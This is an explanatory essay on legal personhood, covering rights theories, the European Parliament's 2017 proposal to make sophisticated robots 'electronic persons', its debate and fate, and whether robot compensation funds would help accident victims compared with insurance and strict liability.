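# Legal Personhood for Robots and the Rights of the Dead and Incapacitated

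## What it means to be a person in law

A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights, bear duties, or both, in its own name. Adults and children are legal persons, and so are companies, universities, cities and states. In paragraph 59(f) of a 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" who would be responsible for the damage they cause. Lawyers and AI researchers objected. The dispute also revived an older question about whether a holder of rights has to be aware of anything. It is not obvious that it does, because the law protects the dead and people in comas who are aware of nothing.

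Lawyers divide legal persons into two classes. A natural person is a human being with legal personhood, a status that humans have from birth until death in Western legal systems. A juristic person is a non-human body, such as a company, with its own legal standing. The Latin word *persona* originally meant an actor's mask, as Novelli, Floridi and Sartor recount in *AI as Legal Persons*, and Roman lawyers used it for the roles a human being could play in law, such as debtor, owner or plaintiff.

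The mask is still a good picture of a company. In *Legal Personhood*, the legal scholar Visa Kurki (2023) imagines a vet named Mary who wants to keep her business debts separate from her private ones. Where the law allows one-person companies, she can set up Mary Inc. and then sign contracts and own property under either name. Mary Inc. has no body, and no mind besides Mary's, yet it owns the equipment and owes the suppliers. If Mary sells the company, it remains the same legal person with somebody else behind the mask. The device dates back at least to Roman cities, which owned property and made contracts in their own names. Medieval monasteries held property that the monks themselves could not. Pope Innocent IV called such bodies fictional persons, which meant that nobody could excommunicate them.

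A newborn is a legal person for different reasons. She cannot sign anything, sue anyone or understand a contract, but she can own property, a guardian can make contracts in her name, and a person who injures her may have to compensate her. Kurki calls this passive legal personhood, which means holding protections without having to act or bear duties. An ordinary adult has active legal personhood and can make contracts, manage property and take legal responsibility for their actions. A legal person therefore need not be human, as the company shows, or able to act.

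### Rights and the duties that match them

The word "right" has several meanings that lawyers find it useful to distinguish. Jane has a right to look at her neighbour's garden from her window, in the sense that she does nothing wrong by looking, but her neighbour may still put up a tall fence. An employee's right to her wages, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, is stronger because her employer has to pay them. The American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, whose analysis from the 1910s most writers still follow, reserved the strict sense of "right" for cases like the employee's, which are called claim-rights. A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it.

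A person has a claim-right only if someone owes a duty to her. A rich person may have a moral duty to give to charity, but she does not owe it to any particular recipient, so if she gives nothing she does wrong without wronging anyone in particular. By contrast, an employer who withholds wages wrongs the employee. Some claim-rights hold against one party, as with wages, and others against everybody, as with an owner's right that people stay out of her house. An owner usually also has the power to waive the duty by inviting someone in, or to transfer her right by selling.

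Philosophers disagree about whether every claim-right has a matching duty from the start. Neil MacCormick, a Scottish legal philosopher, pointed to a law that gives surviving children a share in a dead parent's estate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* describes his example, the children have a right against the executor at once, but nobody owes them the duty until a court appoints one. Other theorists, including Matthew Kramer, still maintain that rights and duties always come in pairs.

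### A baby inherits a house

The two main theories of rights differ on what makes a duty one that is owed to a particular person. An example shows the difference. Suppose a grandmother dies and leaves her house to Ella, who is six weeks old, and a tenant living there must pay rent. Who has the right to be paid?

On the interest theory, a right protects an interest of its holder. In Joseph Raz's version, a person has a right when some aspect of her well-being is reason enough to place others under a duty. Ella is better off with the rent than without it, so she has a right to it, even though she has never heard of the tenant. The house doesn't have to be a good investment either. MacCormick mentioned slum properties, let at controlled rents, that give their owners nothing but trouble. The owners still have rights, because duties of that kind typically benefit the people they are owed to.

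On the will theory, a right gives its holder control over another person's duty. H. L. A. Hart, the theory's best-known modern defender, described the right-holder as a "small-scale sovereign" who can enforce the duty or waive it. Ella can do neither, so some will theorists accept that she has no right. Carl Wellman reached this conclusion after what he called "a period of intellectual and emotional crisis". Hart took the same view in a 1955 article, arguing that talk of babies' rights adds nothing to the plain statement that it is wrong to ill-treat babies. He later disowned the article and held that the right can be Ella's as long as a representative exercises it for her. Hillel Steiner gives the right to the adults who look after the child.

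Steiner's answer fits the law badly. Kurki (2018), in *Rights, Harming and Wronging*, discusses a similar case, in which a woman named Gilly wrongfully injures baby Sam and must pay £5,000. Western legal systems do not treat this money as the parent's to spend. If the right to compensation belonged to Sam's parent, Gilly would have wronged the parent, and the money should be the parent's. In civil-law countries such as France and Germany, whose law descends from Roman law through codes, the child has title to the money, and it cannot go towards the parent's debts. In common-law countries, a court would probably place it in a trust for the child. The same arrangements exist for inherited property, so Ella keeps her house even if her father goes bankrupt.

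Hart's later answer is better, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* explains a difficulty with it too. A representative who simply does what is best for Ella is protecting her interests, which fits the interest theory instead. To stay with the will theory, the representative has to choose as Ella would if she could, and nobody knows what a six-week-old would want done about a lease. Hart could at least say that Ella will one day make her own choices, but this isn't true of a patient who will never wake up.

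MacCormick thought children were a test case for the will theory, which he held must be false because children obviously have rights. A convinced will theorist can instead start from the theory and conclude that children have none. That reply is at least consistent as an account of moral rights, but it is much harder to accept as an account of *legal* rights, since courts already award money to babies and keep it for them.

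The interest theory has the opposite fault of letting in too many people. If your spouse wins the lottery, you have a strong interest in the payout, but the lottery company owes you nothing. Kurki gives the example of a woman who spends her social security at the only grocery in the area. The grocer gains from the state's duty to pay her, so a careless interest theorist would have to give him a right to the payment too. Kurki, developing a test of Kramer's, asks what one must show to prove that the state broke its duty. One must show that the woman did not get her money, but not that the grocer lost sales, so the right is hers. This test excludes the grocer and the spouse, but it does not settle what sort of thing can have interests, which is the harder problem for robots. A comatose patient could hold rights under the interest theory but not the will theory, while a machine that bargained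 competently and felt nothing might hold them under the will theory but not the interest theory.

### One right, or a bundle of them

Most lawyers have held that anyone who has a legal right is a legal person, or something close to that. Kurki calls this the orthodox view. In its simplest version, a legal person is anything that holds at least one legal right or duty. A stricter version requires both. A New York court relied on the stricter version in 2014 when it refused to treat a chimpanzee as a legal person, reasoning that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. Babies cannot bear them either, so this version would exclude Ella. A third version, common in civil-law countries, requires only that the law treat the entity as *capable* of holding rights.

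Kurki's main objection is that the orthodox view clashes with other things lawyers believe. Animal welfare laws protect animals from some kinds of cruelty, and on the interest theory those protections are rights. Slaves in the United States before the Civil War had similar protections and could also appeal against criminal convictions, which looks like a right even to a will theorist. Yet lawyers generally classify animals today, and slaves then, as non-persons. If one right were enough, both groups would have been legal persons all along. Kurki's *Why Things Can Hold Rights* extends the objection to other cases. The orthodox view combined with the interest theory implies that a foetus is already a legal person wherever the law restricts abortion, while combining it with the will theory implies that a newborn is not a legal person.

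His alternative, the bundle theory, treats legal personhood as a collection of separable parts, similar to how lawyers often treat ownership. He calls these parts incidents. An entity can hold some without the rest, and it counts as a legal person when it holds a large number of them.

| Incidents in the bundle | Newborn child | Adult of sound mind | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive: strong protection of life, liberty and body; owning property; benefiting from contracts; not being property | Yes | Yes | Some protection from cruelty, but people can own it |
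| Passive: standing in court, victim status in criminal law, compensation for harm | Yes, through a representative | Yes | Usually not |
| Active: making contracts and managing one's own affairs | No | Yes | No |
| Active: responsibility for crimes and for harm to others | No | Yes | No |

Some cases do not fit neatly into the table. Some American states let owners leave money in trust for a pet, and Kurki thinks one could say that such a pet already owns property, which is a large part of the bundle. Slaves were property and could not make enforceable contracts, but they were answerable for crimes. A medieval outlaw was neither a person nor a thing, because he lost his rights without becoming anyone's property.

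Kurki also argues against defining personhood as a mere capacity for rights. A woman might be able to own property and make contracts, while anyone could hit or kill her without legal consequences. She would have the capacity for rights that matters in private law, but calling her a legal person would still be strange.

A disadvantage of the bundle theory is that it gives legal personhood a gradual boundary, as Kurki has to admit, whereas the orthodox view draws a fairly sharp line. Raffael Fasel has proposed a compromise that defines a legal person as a holder of *fundamental* rights. This definition is short and would exclude animals under present law. For thinking about robots, though, the bundle theory has a clear advantage. Someone who learns that a robot is a legal person in the simplest orthodox sense learns only that it has at least one right or duty, whereas the bundle theory lets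 one ask which incidents a proposal would grant and which it would withhold.

### Mattering, having rights and having duties

People arguing about robots tend to conflate three questions: whether robots matter morally, whether they should have legal rights, and whether they should have legal duties. Existing cases show that the answers can differ widely.

A being matters morally if others can wrong it. A newborn matters in this sense and has legal rights. A company also has legal rights, though few people think its interests have moral value in themselves. Raz allowed for both by holding that an entity can have rights only if its well-being is of ultimate value or it is an artificial person, such as a corporation. So there are two kinds of reason for making something a legal person. Kurki, borrowing a distinction from the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, calls a reason intrinsic if it concerns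 what the entity itself deserves, and instrumental if it concerns anything else, such as the economic benefits of having companies. Someone can support legal rights for robots on instrumental grounds while thinking that robots don't matter morally.

Duties can also exist separately from rights. Ella's house is subject to property tax, and many civil-law scholars would say that the duty to pay it is hers. Kurki finds this odd, since nobody expects a baby to do anything. Her guardian has to make sure the tax is paid, and if the guardian changes, the new one takes over that job. Slaves were in the reverse position, since they were fully subject to criminal punishment but had very few rights. The European Parliament's proposal started from duties because it was meant to find someone to pay for damage. A robot could owe compensation and own a fund to pay it from, yet have no protection against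 its owner switching it off.

The effect of granting AI systems legal personhood therefore depends largely on which existing kind of legal person a legislator takes as the model. Novelli and colleagues point out that treating AI systems like children would protect them from harm and let them receive benefits, but would not let them make contracts or sue on their own. Treating them like companies would let them do both, but would give them much less protection.

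Whether robots could be legal persons is a separate question from whether they should be. *Do Animals and Dead People Have Legal Rights?* (Kramer 2001) separates the conceptual question of what can hold legal rights from the moral and political questions, and all of these from the empirical one. David Gunkel and Jordan Wales think the conceptual question is easy, because an AI system can be a legal person as soon as a legislature or court decides that it is. Kurki replies that there must be some limit, because it is hard to see what a statute would mean if it gave legal personhood to a sip of coffee he took on a June afternoon in 2022. He thinks calling something a legal person presupposes that things can go well or badly for it. A parliament can validly pass an act that names a river or a robot as a person, but legal scholars may still conclude that the act is really a set of rules about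 the people around the river or robot.

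## What the European Parliament proposed and what became of it

The idea of the electronic person reached the European Parliament through its Committee on Legal Affairs. In January 2015 the committee set up a working group on legal questions raised by robots and AI. Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg, became rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and steers it through. Her draft of 31 May 2016, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016), set out the idea. The committee adopted an amended version on 12 January 2017, and the full Parliament voted on 16 February. Most of the text was about other subjects, such as driverless cars, care robots, drones, jobs and a code of ethics for engineers, and electronic personality was the last item in a list of six.

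### Why a learning robot looked like a legal problem

Suppose a delivery robot learns from experience that cutting across a cycle lane saves time. While doing so, it knocks down a cyclist, breaking her arm and ruining her bicycle. Who has to compensate her?

Under ordinary fault rules, Marta needs to find someone who was careless. *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the European Parliament resolution that came out of Delvaux's draft, describes this as finding a human who could have foreseen and avoided the harm (recital AD, one of the lettered reasons before the numbered requests). The robot's owner will reply that he knew nothing about the shortcut, and the programmer will reply that nobody wrote it into the code. Marta could instead rely on the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, which makes a producer pay even if it wasn't careless. She would have to prove her damage, a defect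 in the robot and a causal link between them, and the manufacturer will answer that the robot had no defect when it left the factory.

Recital AB states that the more autonomous robots are, the less one can regard them as simple tools in the hands of a manufacturer, owner or user. Parliament therefore asked whether the ordinary liability rules were still sufficient when nobody could trace the harm back to a particular human. Recital AF goes further, stating that the traditional rules "will not suffice" once a robot can take autonomous decisions, because they would not identify who must pay. Recital AG makes a similar claim about contracts, where a machine might choose whom to deal with and negotiate the terms itself.

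Parliament defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without external control, and called this ability "purely technological". Its suggested definition of a smart robot required sensors or an exchange of data with the surroundings, behaviour that adapts, at least a minor physical support, and the absence of biological life. Learning from experience was optional, even though Parliament blamed learning for the unpredictability that made the law hard to apply. Under this definition, an electronic person, like a company, would not have needed to be aware of anything or to feel anything.

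The argument from autonomy is weaker than recital AF suggests. Parliament accepted in recital AD that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does, which means they would pay whether or not they were at fault. A strictly liable owner would have to pay for Marta's arm however surprising the shortcut was. The liability gap appears only where the law requires fault or a defect, and a legislature can close it by removing that requirement. Parliament also understated the scope of the 1985 directive when it wrote in recital AH that the directive covers only manufacturing defects. The directive defines a defective product as one that lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and this includes bad design. A robot that can teach itself to drive into cyclists is arguably defective under that definition from the day it leaves the factory.

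Proving a defect in complicated software is expensive, and lawyers disagreed about whether software on its own was a "product" under the 1985 directive. These difficulties are reasons to revise the rules on proof and on products, but creating a new kind of legal person requires a further argument.

### The six items of paragraph 59

In paragraph 59, Parliament asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" the implications of all possible legal solutions when assessing the impact of a future law, and listed six such solutions.

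Item (a) was compulsory insurance for specific categories of robots. Producers or owners would have to take out cover, as car owners do, and Marta would claim from the insurer. Parliament noted in paragraph 57 that motor insurance covers what human drivers do, whereas robot insurance would have to take into account everyone in the chain who might be responsible.

Item (b) was a compensation fund, which would pay when no insurance did. The adopted text asks for a fund that would "not only" guarantee compensation for uninsured damage, with no "but also" to follow. In Delvaux's draft, the fund would also have allowed financial operations "in the interests of the robot", and her examples were investments, donations and payments to robots for their services. That half of the sentence was deleted, and the "not only" was left in by mistake. The deletion matters because a robot with a fund that collects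 its wages and invests them for its benefit has something very close to property.

Under item (c), a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who paid into a fund, or who jointly took out insurance, could benefit from limited liability. Delvaux's draft had limited claims for property damage to the money in the fund and left other claims unlimited. The adopted item omits this distinction, but item (e) still mentions the limits of the fund's liability for property damage, and in paragraph 52 Parliament insisted that for other kinds of damage a victim should not receive less merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. If the fund ran short, Marta might get back only part of the price of her bicycle, but she should still receive full compensation for her arm.

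Item (d) left the Commission to decide whether to set up a single fund for all smart autonomous robots or one for each category, and whether contributors would pay once, when a robot went on sale, or at intervals during its lifetime.

Item (e) was a register that would give each robot an individual number linking it to its fund. Anyone dealing with the robot could then look up the type of fund, the limits on what it would pay and the names of the contributors. Prospective lenders can use a company register in a similar way.

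Item (f) was electronic personhood, which Parliament suggested only "in the long run" and for "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots". It added that electronic personality might also apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal with third parties independently, which would matter mainly for contracts.

The first five items would work without the sixth. An insurer can pay Marta while the robot remains a thing, just as motor insurers pay the victims of car accidents, and a register can list objects as easily as persons. Item (f) would add a new debtor, the robot itself, which would owe Marta the money. Parliament did not explain why victims would be better off with this debtor than with the owner or the maker, and whether they would be depends largely on how much money was available to pay the robot's debts. Parliament also did not specify who would manage that money or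 represent the robot in court.

### How the robots lost their rights

The proposal became considerably more cautious between May 2016 and February 2017.

| Point | Delvaux's draft, May 2016 | Adopted resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| What electronic persons have | "specific rights and obligations", including the duty to make good damage | Responsibility for making good damage; no mention of rights |
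| When | No date | "in the long run" |
| Robots that decide or deal with others on their own | "applying" electronic personality | "possibly applying" it |
| What robots are in law | Natural persons, legal persons, animals, objects, or a new category with its own rights and duties | Existing categories, or a new one with its own "features and implications" |
| Basic liability rule | Strict liability | The Commission to decide between strict liability and a "risk management" approach |
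| Effect of greater autonomy | Other parties bear less responsibility | The robot's trainer bears more |

The committee removed the proposed rights for robots from the draft. Its members approved the report by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to MacSurfer's *Robot kill switches & legal status*, a news item on the vote. That item quotes the phrase "specific rights and obligations" as if the committee had just endorsed it, but the phrase comes from the May draft. Gènéthique's *European Parliament*, a hostile commentary on the amended version, uses the newer wording, which describes a status to be created in the "long term". Delvaux's (2017) *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the text the committee sent to the full Parliament, already has recitals AB to AD in their final form. Some readers of the news in January 2017 would therefore have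 thought that Parliament was about to vote on rights for robots that the committee had already removed.

The adopted version of item (f) removed the open-ended promise of "specific rights." In the terms of the bundle theory, it would grant the robot one active incident, responsibility for harm, and no passive ones. But it is hard to have a debtor with no rights. If the robot is to pay Marta, some money must count as the robot's, and if its owner can empty the account the day before the trial, the robot's status is useless to her. A workable version of item (f) would probably have needed a few property rights after all, or some arrangement with the same effect, and the resolution did not settle this.

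The reversal on autonomy is, if anything, more important. Under Delvaux's draft, other parties would bear less responsibility the more capable a robot was of learning. Applied to Marta's accident, this would let a company reduce what it owed by selling a less predictable robot. Under paragraph 56 of the adopted text, greater autonomy and longer training instead increase the responsibility of whoever trained the robot. Parliament added that "at least at the present stage" responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. The resolution therefore combines a present rule that humans are responsible for robots with a suggestion for a later time when a robot might be responsible for itself.

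The final text also omits a passing reference to self-awareness. Delvaux's draft treated Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as addressed to designers, producers and operators "until such time, if ever, that robots become or are made self-aware". The final recital applies the laws to the same people without that condition, including when their robots can learn for themselves. The electronic personhood that Parliament voted on was unrelated to machine consciousness.

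### The debate and the vote

Many members understood the proposal differently. The European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017), the Polish edition of the record for 15 February, prints the debate in the speakers' own languages. Delvaux opened by saying that robots are not human and that nobody meant to treat them as if they were. She talked about liability and did not mention electronic persons. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, answered that it was "pure science fiction" to think of robots as humans. Gilles Lebreton of the French far right argued that no artificial intelligence could match the spiritual existence of the human person, citing the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain.

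The most heated exchange began when Arne Gericke, a German conservative, compared the report to a pulp novel. He called legal personality for robots a bioethical "no-go" and read out a sentence about the need to create a special legal status for them. He left out that this was a long-term option, one of several for the Commission to study. Evelyn Regner, an Austrian Socialist, replied that companies have legal personality too and asked whether Gericke had read the report.

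Regner was right that a legal person need not be human, but Gericke's answer to her was better than his speech. He did not want a car to have legal personality while its manufacturer escaped liability. Lebreton made the same objection alongside his religious one, and would have gone no further than compulsory insurance and a guarantee fund. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal who later became prime minister, disliked both electronic personality and strict liability because she thought they shifted all responsibility onto robots or manufacturers and left users passive. Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green, wanted a natural or legal person to be responsible for every decision a robot makes, with no gaps in liability.

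Few speakers defended item (f) directly. Andrejs Mamikins, a Latvian Socialist, gave the clearest defence after the vote, in an explanation that appears in the European Parliament's *Ρυθμίσεις αστικού δικαίου στον τομέα της ρομποτικής* (2017), the Greek edition of the record for 16 February. He thought electronic personality could make it easier to compensate victims "when human responsibility cannot be fully attributed". In the same record, Branislav Škripek, a Slovak conservative, objected to giving human rights to artificial intelligence, though the resolution did not do so.

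Opponents also tried to change the text on the floor. Gericke had asked the chamber to support amendments 4 to 8, and Pavel Svoboda, a Czech Christian Democrat who backed the report as a whole, said he would vote for amendments against the special status. The European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), the Polish edition of the minutes, shows that amendment 4 lapsed because several members withdrew their signatures, leaving it with fewer than the required 38. Members voted separately on the words "at least at the present stage" in paragraph 56 and on the half of recital AC that raises the possibility of a new legal category. Both passages are in the adopted text, and so is item (f).

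The full Parliament accepted a study of electronic persons but removed the committee's passages on a possible tax on the work of robots and a debate about a general basic income. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* reports that Delvaux was disappointed with a "coalition of the right" that refused an open debate.

Accounts of the final vote differ. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary in its online Legislative Observatory, gives 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions. The press release that the European Parliament (2017) issued that afternoon gives 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions. Agence Europe and EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU-wide liability rules* (2017) give the same figures as the press release, although EU Reporter seems to have reprinted it. The figure of 396 is probably right, since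 two news services and Parliament's press office used it at the time. The resolution passed by more than three to one on either count.

Parliament's recommendations were not binding. The Commission normally has the sole power to propose EU legislation, and Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union only allows Parliament to ask it to do so. EU Reporter explained that the Commission could refuse but had to give reasons. Before electronic personhood could become law, the Commission would have had to study the idea, support it and propose legislation, and then Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, would both have had to adopt it. The idea never got past the first of these steps.

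### What the EU did instead

The Commission was unenthusiastic from the beginning. Commissioner Carlos Moedas, who replied for it in the European Parliament debate, listed the EU laws that already applied to robots and said that the Commission was reviewing the 1985 directive. He added that Parliament's ideas would need wider consultation and deeper analysis before anyone could draw conclusions. He did not mention electronic persons. Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's business, lists the Commission's formal reply as document SP(2017)310. In paragraph 65, Parliament had requested a directive on civil law rules for robotics, but none followed.

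Experts and advisory bodies advised against item (f) both before and after the vote. In a 2016 study commissioned by the European Parliament, the French legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans reviewed the draft and called the idea of robot personality unhelpful and inappropriate. In May 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, opposed any legal personality for robots, arguing that it would weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Robotics and law experts objected in an open letter to the Commission in April 2018. In June 2019 the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI asked policymakers not to establish legal personality for AI systems.

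The most detailed answer came in November 2019 from another Commission-appointed group, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. It concluded in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* that autonomous systems do not need legal personality for liability purposes, because existing persons and bodies can and should answer for the harm these systems cause. It proposed strict liability for people who operate risky technology in public places, such as AI-driven robots. Marta would then claim from whoever ran the delivery robot, without proving that anybody was careless. The group also wanted producers to answer for defects that appear after sale, if they still control the product through updates. It kept much of Parliament's items (a) and (b), with compulsory insurance for some risks and compensation funds for victims who cannot collect from anyone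 else, but rejected item (f).

Parliament then changed its position. On 20 October 2020 it adopted three resolutions on AI, covering ethics, civil liability and intellectual property. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who had spoken in the 2017 debate, was rapporteur for the liability resolution, which passed by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions. In that resolution, Parliament reasoned that harm from AI systems is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them, so there was no need to give the systems legal personality. In the intellectual property resolution, it added that legal personality for AI would be inappropriate and could harm human creators' incentives.

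The liability resolution included a complete draft regulation. Operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance, with compensation capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and some other losses. Operators of other systems would be liable unless they could show that they were not at fault. Less than four years earlier, Parliament had thought that autonomous decisions would leave victims with nobody to claim from, but the draft barred all operators from using a system's autonomy as a defence.

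The Commission did not adopt this plan either. In September 2022 it proposed a much more modest AI Liability Directive, which left the basic rules on fault to national law but made cases easier to prove. Courts could order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Marta would normally still have had to prove that the robot's operator had breached a relevant duty, for instance by ignoring instructions to monitor the robot. If she did, a court could under certain conditions presume that the breach had led to the robot's behaviour, unless the operator rebutted the presumption. The proposal contained no electronic person, no strict liability and no compulsory insurance. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year, over Voss's objections.

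A new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, did become law, replacing the one from 1985. EU countries must apply it to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the old rules. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity. The manufacturer must pay for damage caused by a defect, and the victim doesn't have to prove fault. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or certain other businesses in the supply chain.

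Several of the directive's provisions deal with the problems that Parliament described in 2017. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer that keeps control of a product, for example by sending it updates, can be liable for defects that arise later. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, and Marta can show that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume that defect or link unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The directive also no longer lets countries cap a producer's total liability for injuries from identical items, so it has no equivalent of item (c).

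Under the directive, Marta can recover for her arm, and for her bicycle unless she used it exclusively for work, but the robot must still have been defective, even if the defect is only presumed. Manufacturers also keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict it. If the robot was not defective, or if that defence succeeds, she has to rely on national law and either show that an operator was careless or find a rule of strict liability that applies. Since the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, her options under national law differ from one country to another.

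As of December 2026, no EU law makes an AI system a legal person, and none expressly forbids it. The AI Act of 2024, the EU's main law on AI, places its duties on those who provide, deploy, import or distribute AI systems, and the new Product Liability Directive makes businesses liable.

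## Whether an electronic person would pay for the damage it does

Whether electronic persons would have helped accident victims depends on how often existing law leaves victims with nobody to claim compensation from, and how much money the robots would have had.

### An accident that is nobody's fault

Suppose a delivery robot has learned from thousands of trips how early to brake, but one stretch of pavement is unusually slippery after rain. The robot slides into a pedestrian called Jonas and crushes his knee. He can no longer work as a roofer, and his lost earnings and medical care come to €400,000. The operator had maintained the robot properly, and the manufacturer had tested it as thoroughly as anyone in the industry does.

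Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots I*, call the cause of such accidents a design limitation, meaning that the robot met a circumstance nobody had foreseen. Their example is a self-driving car whose software could not have accounted for a particular road being slippery. They think ordinary product liability law would not make the manufacturer pay, because no design can account for every special circumstance. Jonas therefore cannot show fault or a defect, and he falls into a liability gap unless a strict liability rule covers the robot.

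Guerra and colleagues take the term "responsibility gap" from a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias, who argued that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to take responsibility for what it does. He may be right about blame, but the law often makes people pay for things they could not control. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) points out that the owner of an animal can be strictly liable for the harm it does. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist, told Gizmodo that cats also make autonomous decisions, but nobody holds them legally responsible.

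In many accidents that look like Jonas's, someone was careless but the victim cannot prove who or how. Common-law courts have an old doctrine for this, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets them infer carelessness from the accident itself. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, quotes the American jurist William Prosser, who thought the inference could arise even when the accident was "more or less a mystery". The presumptions in the EU's new Product Liability Directive serve a similar purpose.

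*Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (Chesterman, 2020) argues that people often overstate accountability gaps, and the history of aviation gives this view some support. According to Guerra and colleagues, American courts settled fairly early, in cases such as *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), that the airline is liable when an autopilot causes an accident. But an airline employs pilots who have a duty to watch the autopilot and override it. A pavement robot may have nobody watching it, so a court would find it harder to blame the operator.

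### How Jonas would sue the robot

In a 1984 case about baseball pitching machines, the American judge Leon Higginbotham remarked that "robots cannot be sued". Casey explains that he meant they cannot be sued as persons. Courts do hear cases against things, such as the wine in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828). Alexander and colleagues explain that such a case only lets the court decide who gets the casks when their owner is absent or unknown. Unlike the wine, an electronic person would owe money, and Jonas would have to collect it.

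Before the accident, the robot goes on the register and receives a number. Suppose its manufacturer and its owner together put €100,000 into an account that belongs to the robot, and nobody else is liable for what it does. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) The money comes from people, though it is now in the robot's name. If the robot instead built up its fund by keeping its delivery fees, its owner would give up that income.

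After the accident, Jonas reads the number off the robot's casing, looks up its account and files a claim against it. Someone has to receive and answer the claim, and a legislator could appoint a representative to do this, as the law does for a child.

The court then needs a reason to hold the robot liable. Parliament wanted electronic persons to be responsible for "any damage they may cause", which sounds like strict liability. If the robot only had to pay when it was careless, the court would need a standard of care for robots. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, explains in Oxford Law Blogs' *Robot Liability* (2018) why such a standard is hard to find, although he is discussing product defects. Comparing a machine with a human driver is misleading, since machines avoid many accidents that humans cause but cause some that a human would have avoided. If courts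 compared each machine with the best one on the market, every other manufacturer would have to pay for all its machines' accidents.

Under strict liability Jonas wins, and the bank pays him €100,000, which empties the account. The robot still owes him €300,000. He could try to have the robot sold, but a used delivery robot is not worth much, and it may belong to its owner rather than itself. If he had sued a strictly liable owner, the robot would at least have been among the owner's assets.

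The legislator also has to decide whether anyone must refill the robot's account. If nobody has to, the next pedestrian the robot injures gets nothing. If the manufacturer and the owner must refill it until every victim is fully compensated, they are liable for all the damage and merely use the robot's account to pay.

### The arithmetic

Suppose the robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident like this one. The expected yearly loss is the probability multiplied by the damage:

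1/1,000 × €400,000 = €400

The fund can pay at most €100,000 per accident, so on average it covers 1/1,000 × €100,000 = €100 a year, and victims bear the other €300. If the probability of an accident is *p*, the damage is *D* and the fund holds *K*, victims bear *p* × (*D* − *K*) on average when *D* exceeds *K*. These are averages over many robots, whereas Jonas himself loses €300,000.

The shortfall can also reduce how much the people behind the robot spend on safety. Suppose a sensor that detects slippery ground costs €150 a year and halves the risk, which reduces the expected loss by €200 a year. A manufacturer that had to pay for all the damage would buy the sensor. But if the manufacturer only has to replace what the fund pays out, the sensor saves it just €50 a year, so it would not buy it.

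Wagner writes that separate legal status for robots would destroy any incentive to take care. This is an exaggeration if the manufacturer must refill the robot's fund, because a quarter of the incentive remains. The claim is accurate if the manufacturer pays in only once and never gets the money back, because it has then lost the €100,000 whatever the robot does, and the sensor saves it no money.

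Individual funds are also an expensive way to cover rare accidents. A company with 1,000 of these robots should expect about one such accident a year. The robots would hold €100 million in total, but Jonas could claim against only one robot's account. If each robot instead paid €400 a year into a common pool, the pool would collect €400,000, enough to compensate Jonas fully in an average year, and an insurer could hold reserves for worse years. Wagner compares a robot's fund to the minimum capital that some companies must have, and thinks compulsory liability insurance would be more efficient.

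### What personhood adds to insurance

Compulsory insurance closes the liability gap only if the law also makes someone liable without fault. A liability insurer pays only when the person it insures is liable, so if the operator is liable only for carelessness and was not careless, the insurer owes Jonas nothing. The party liable without fault could be the robot, but it could equally be the producer or the operator. The table compares these options and leaves out the insurer's administrative costs.

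| Arrangement | Jonas receives | Average yearly loss covered | Average yearly loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only for fault or a defect | Nothing | €0 | €400 |
| Robot liable, with a €100,000 fund | €100,000 | €100 | €300 |
| Robot liable, insured up to €250,000 | €250,000 | €250 | €150 |
| Robot liable, insured up to €400,000 | €400,000 | €400 | €0 |
| Producer or operator strictly liable, with only €100,000 and no insurance | €100,000 | €100 | €300 |
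| Producer or operator strictly liable, and rich enough to pay | €400,000 | €400 | €0 |
| Producer or operator strictly liable, insured up to €400,000 | €400,000 | €400 | €0 |

Jonas's compensation depends on whether someone is strictly liable and how much money is available to pay him, not on whether the debtor is a robot. In 2019, the Commission's expert group on liability similarly argued that making an autonomous car a legal person would be a formality if the car had enough assets to match what victims receive under existing rules. If it had less, victims would try to sue whoever benefited from the car.

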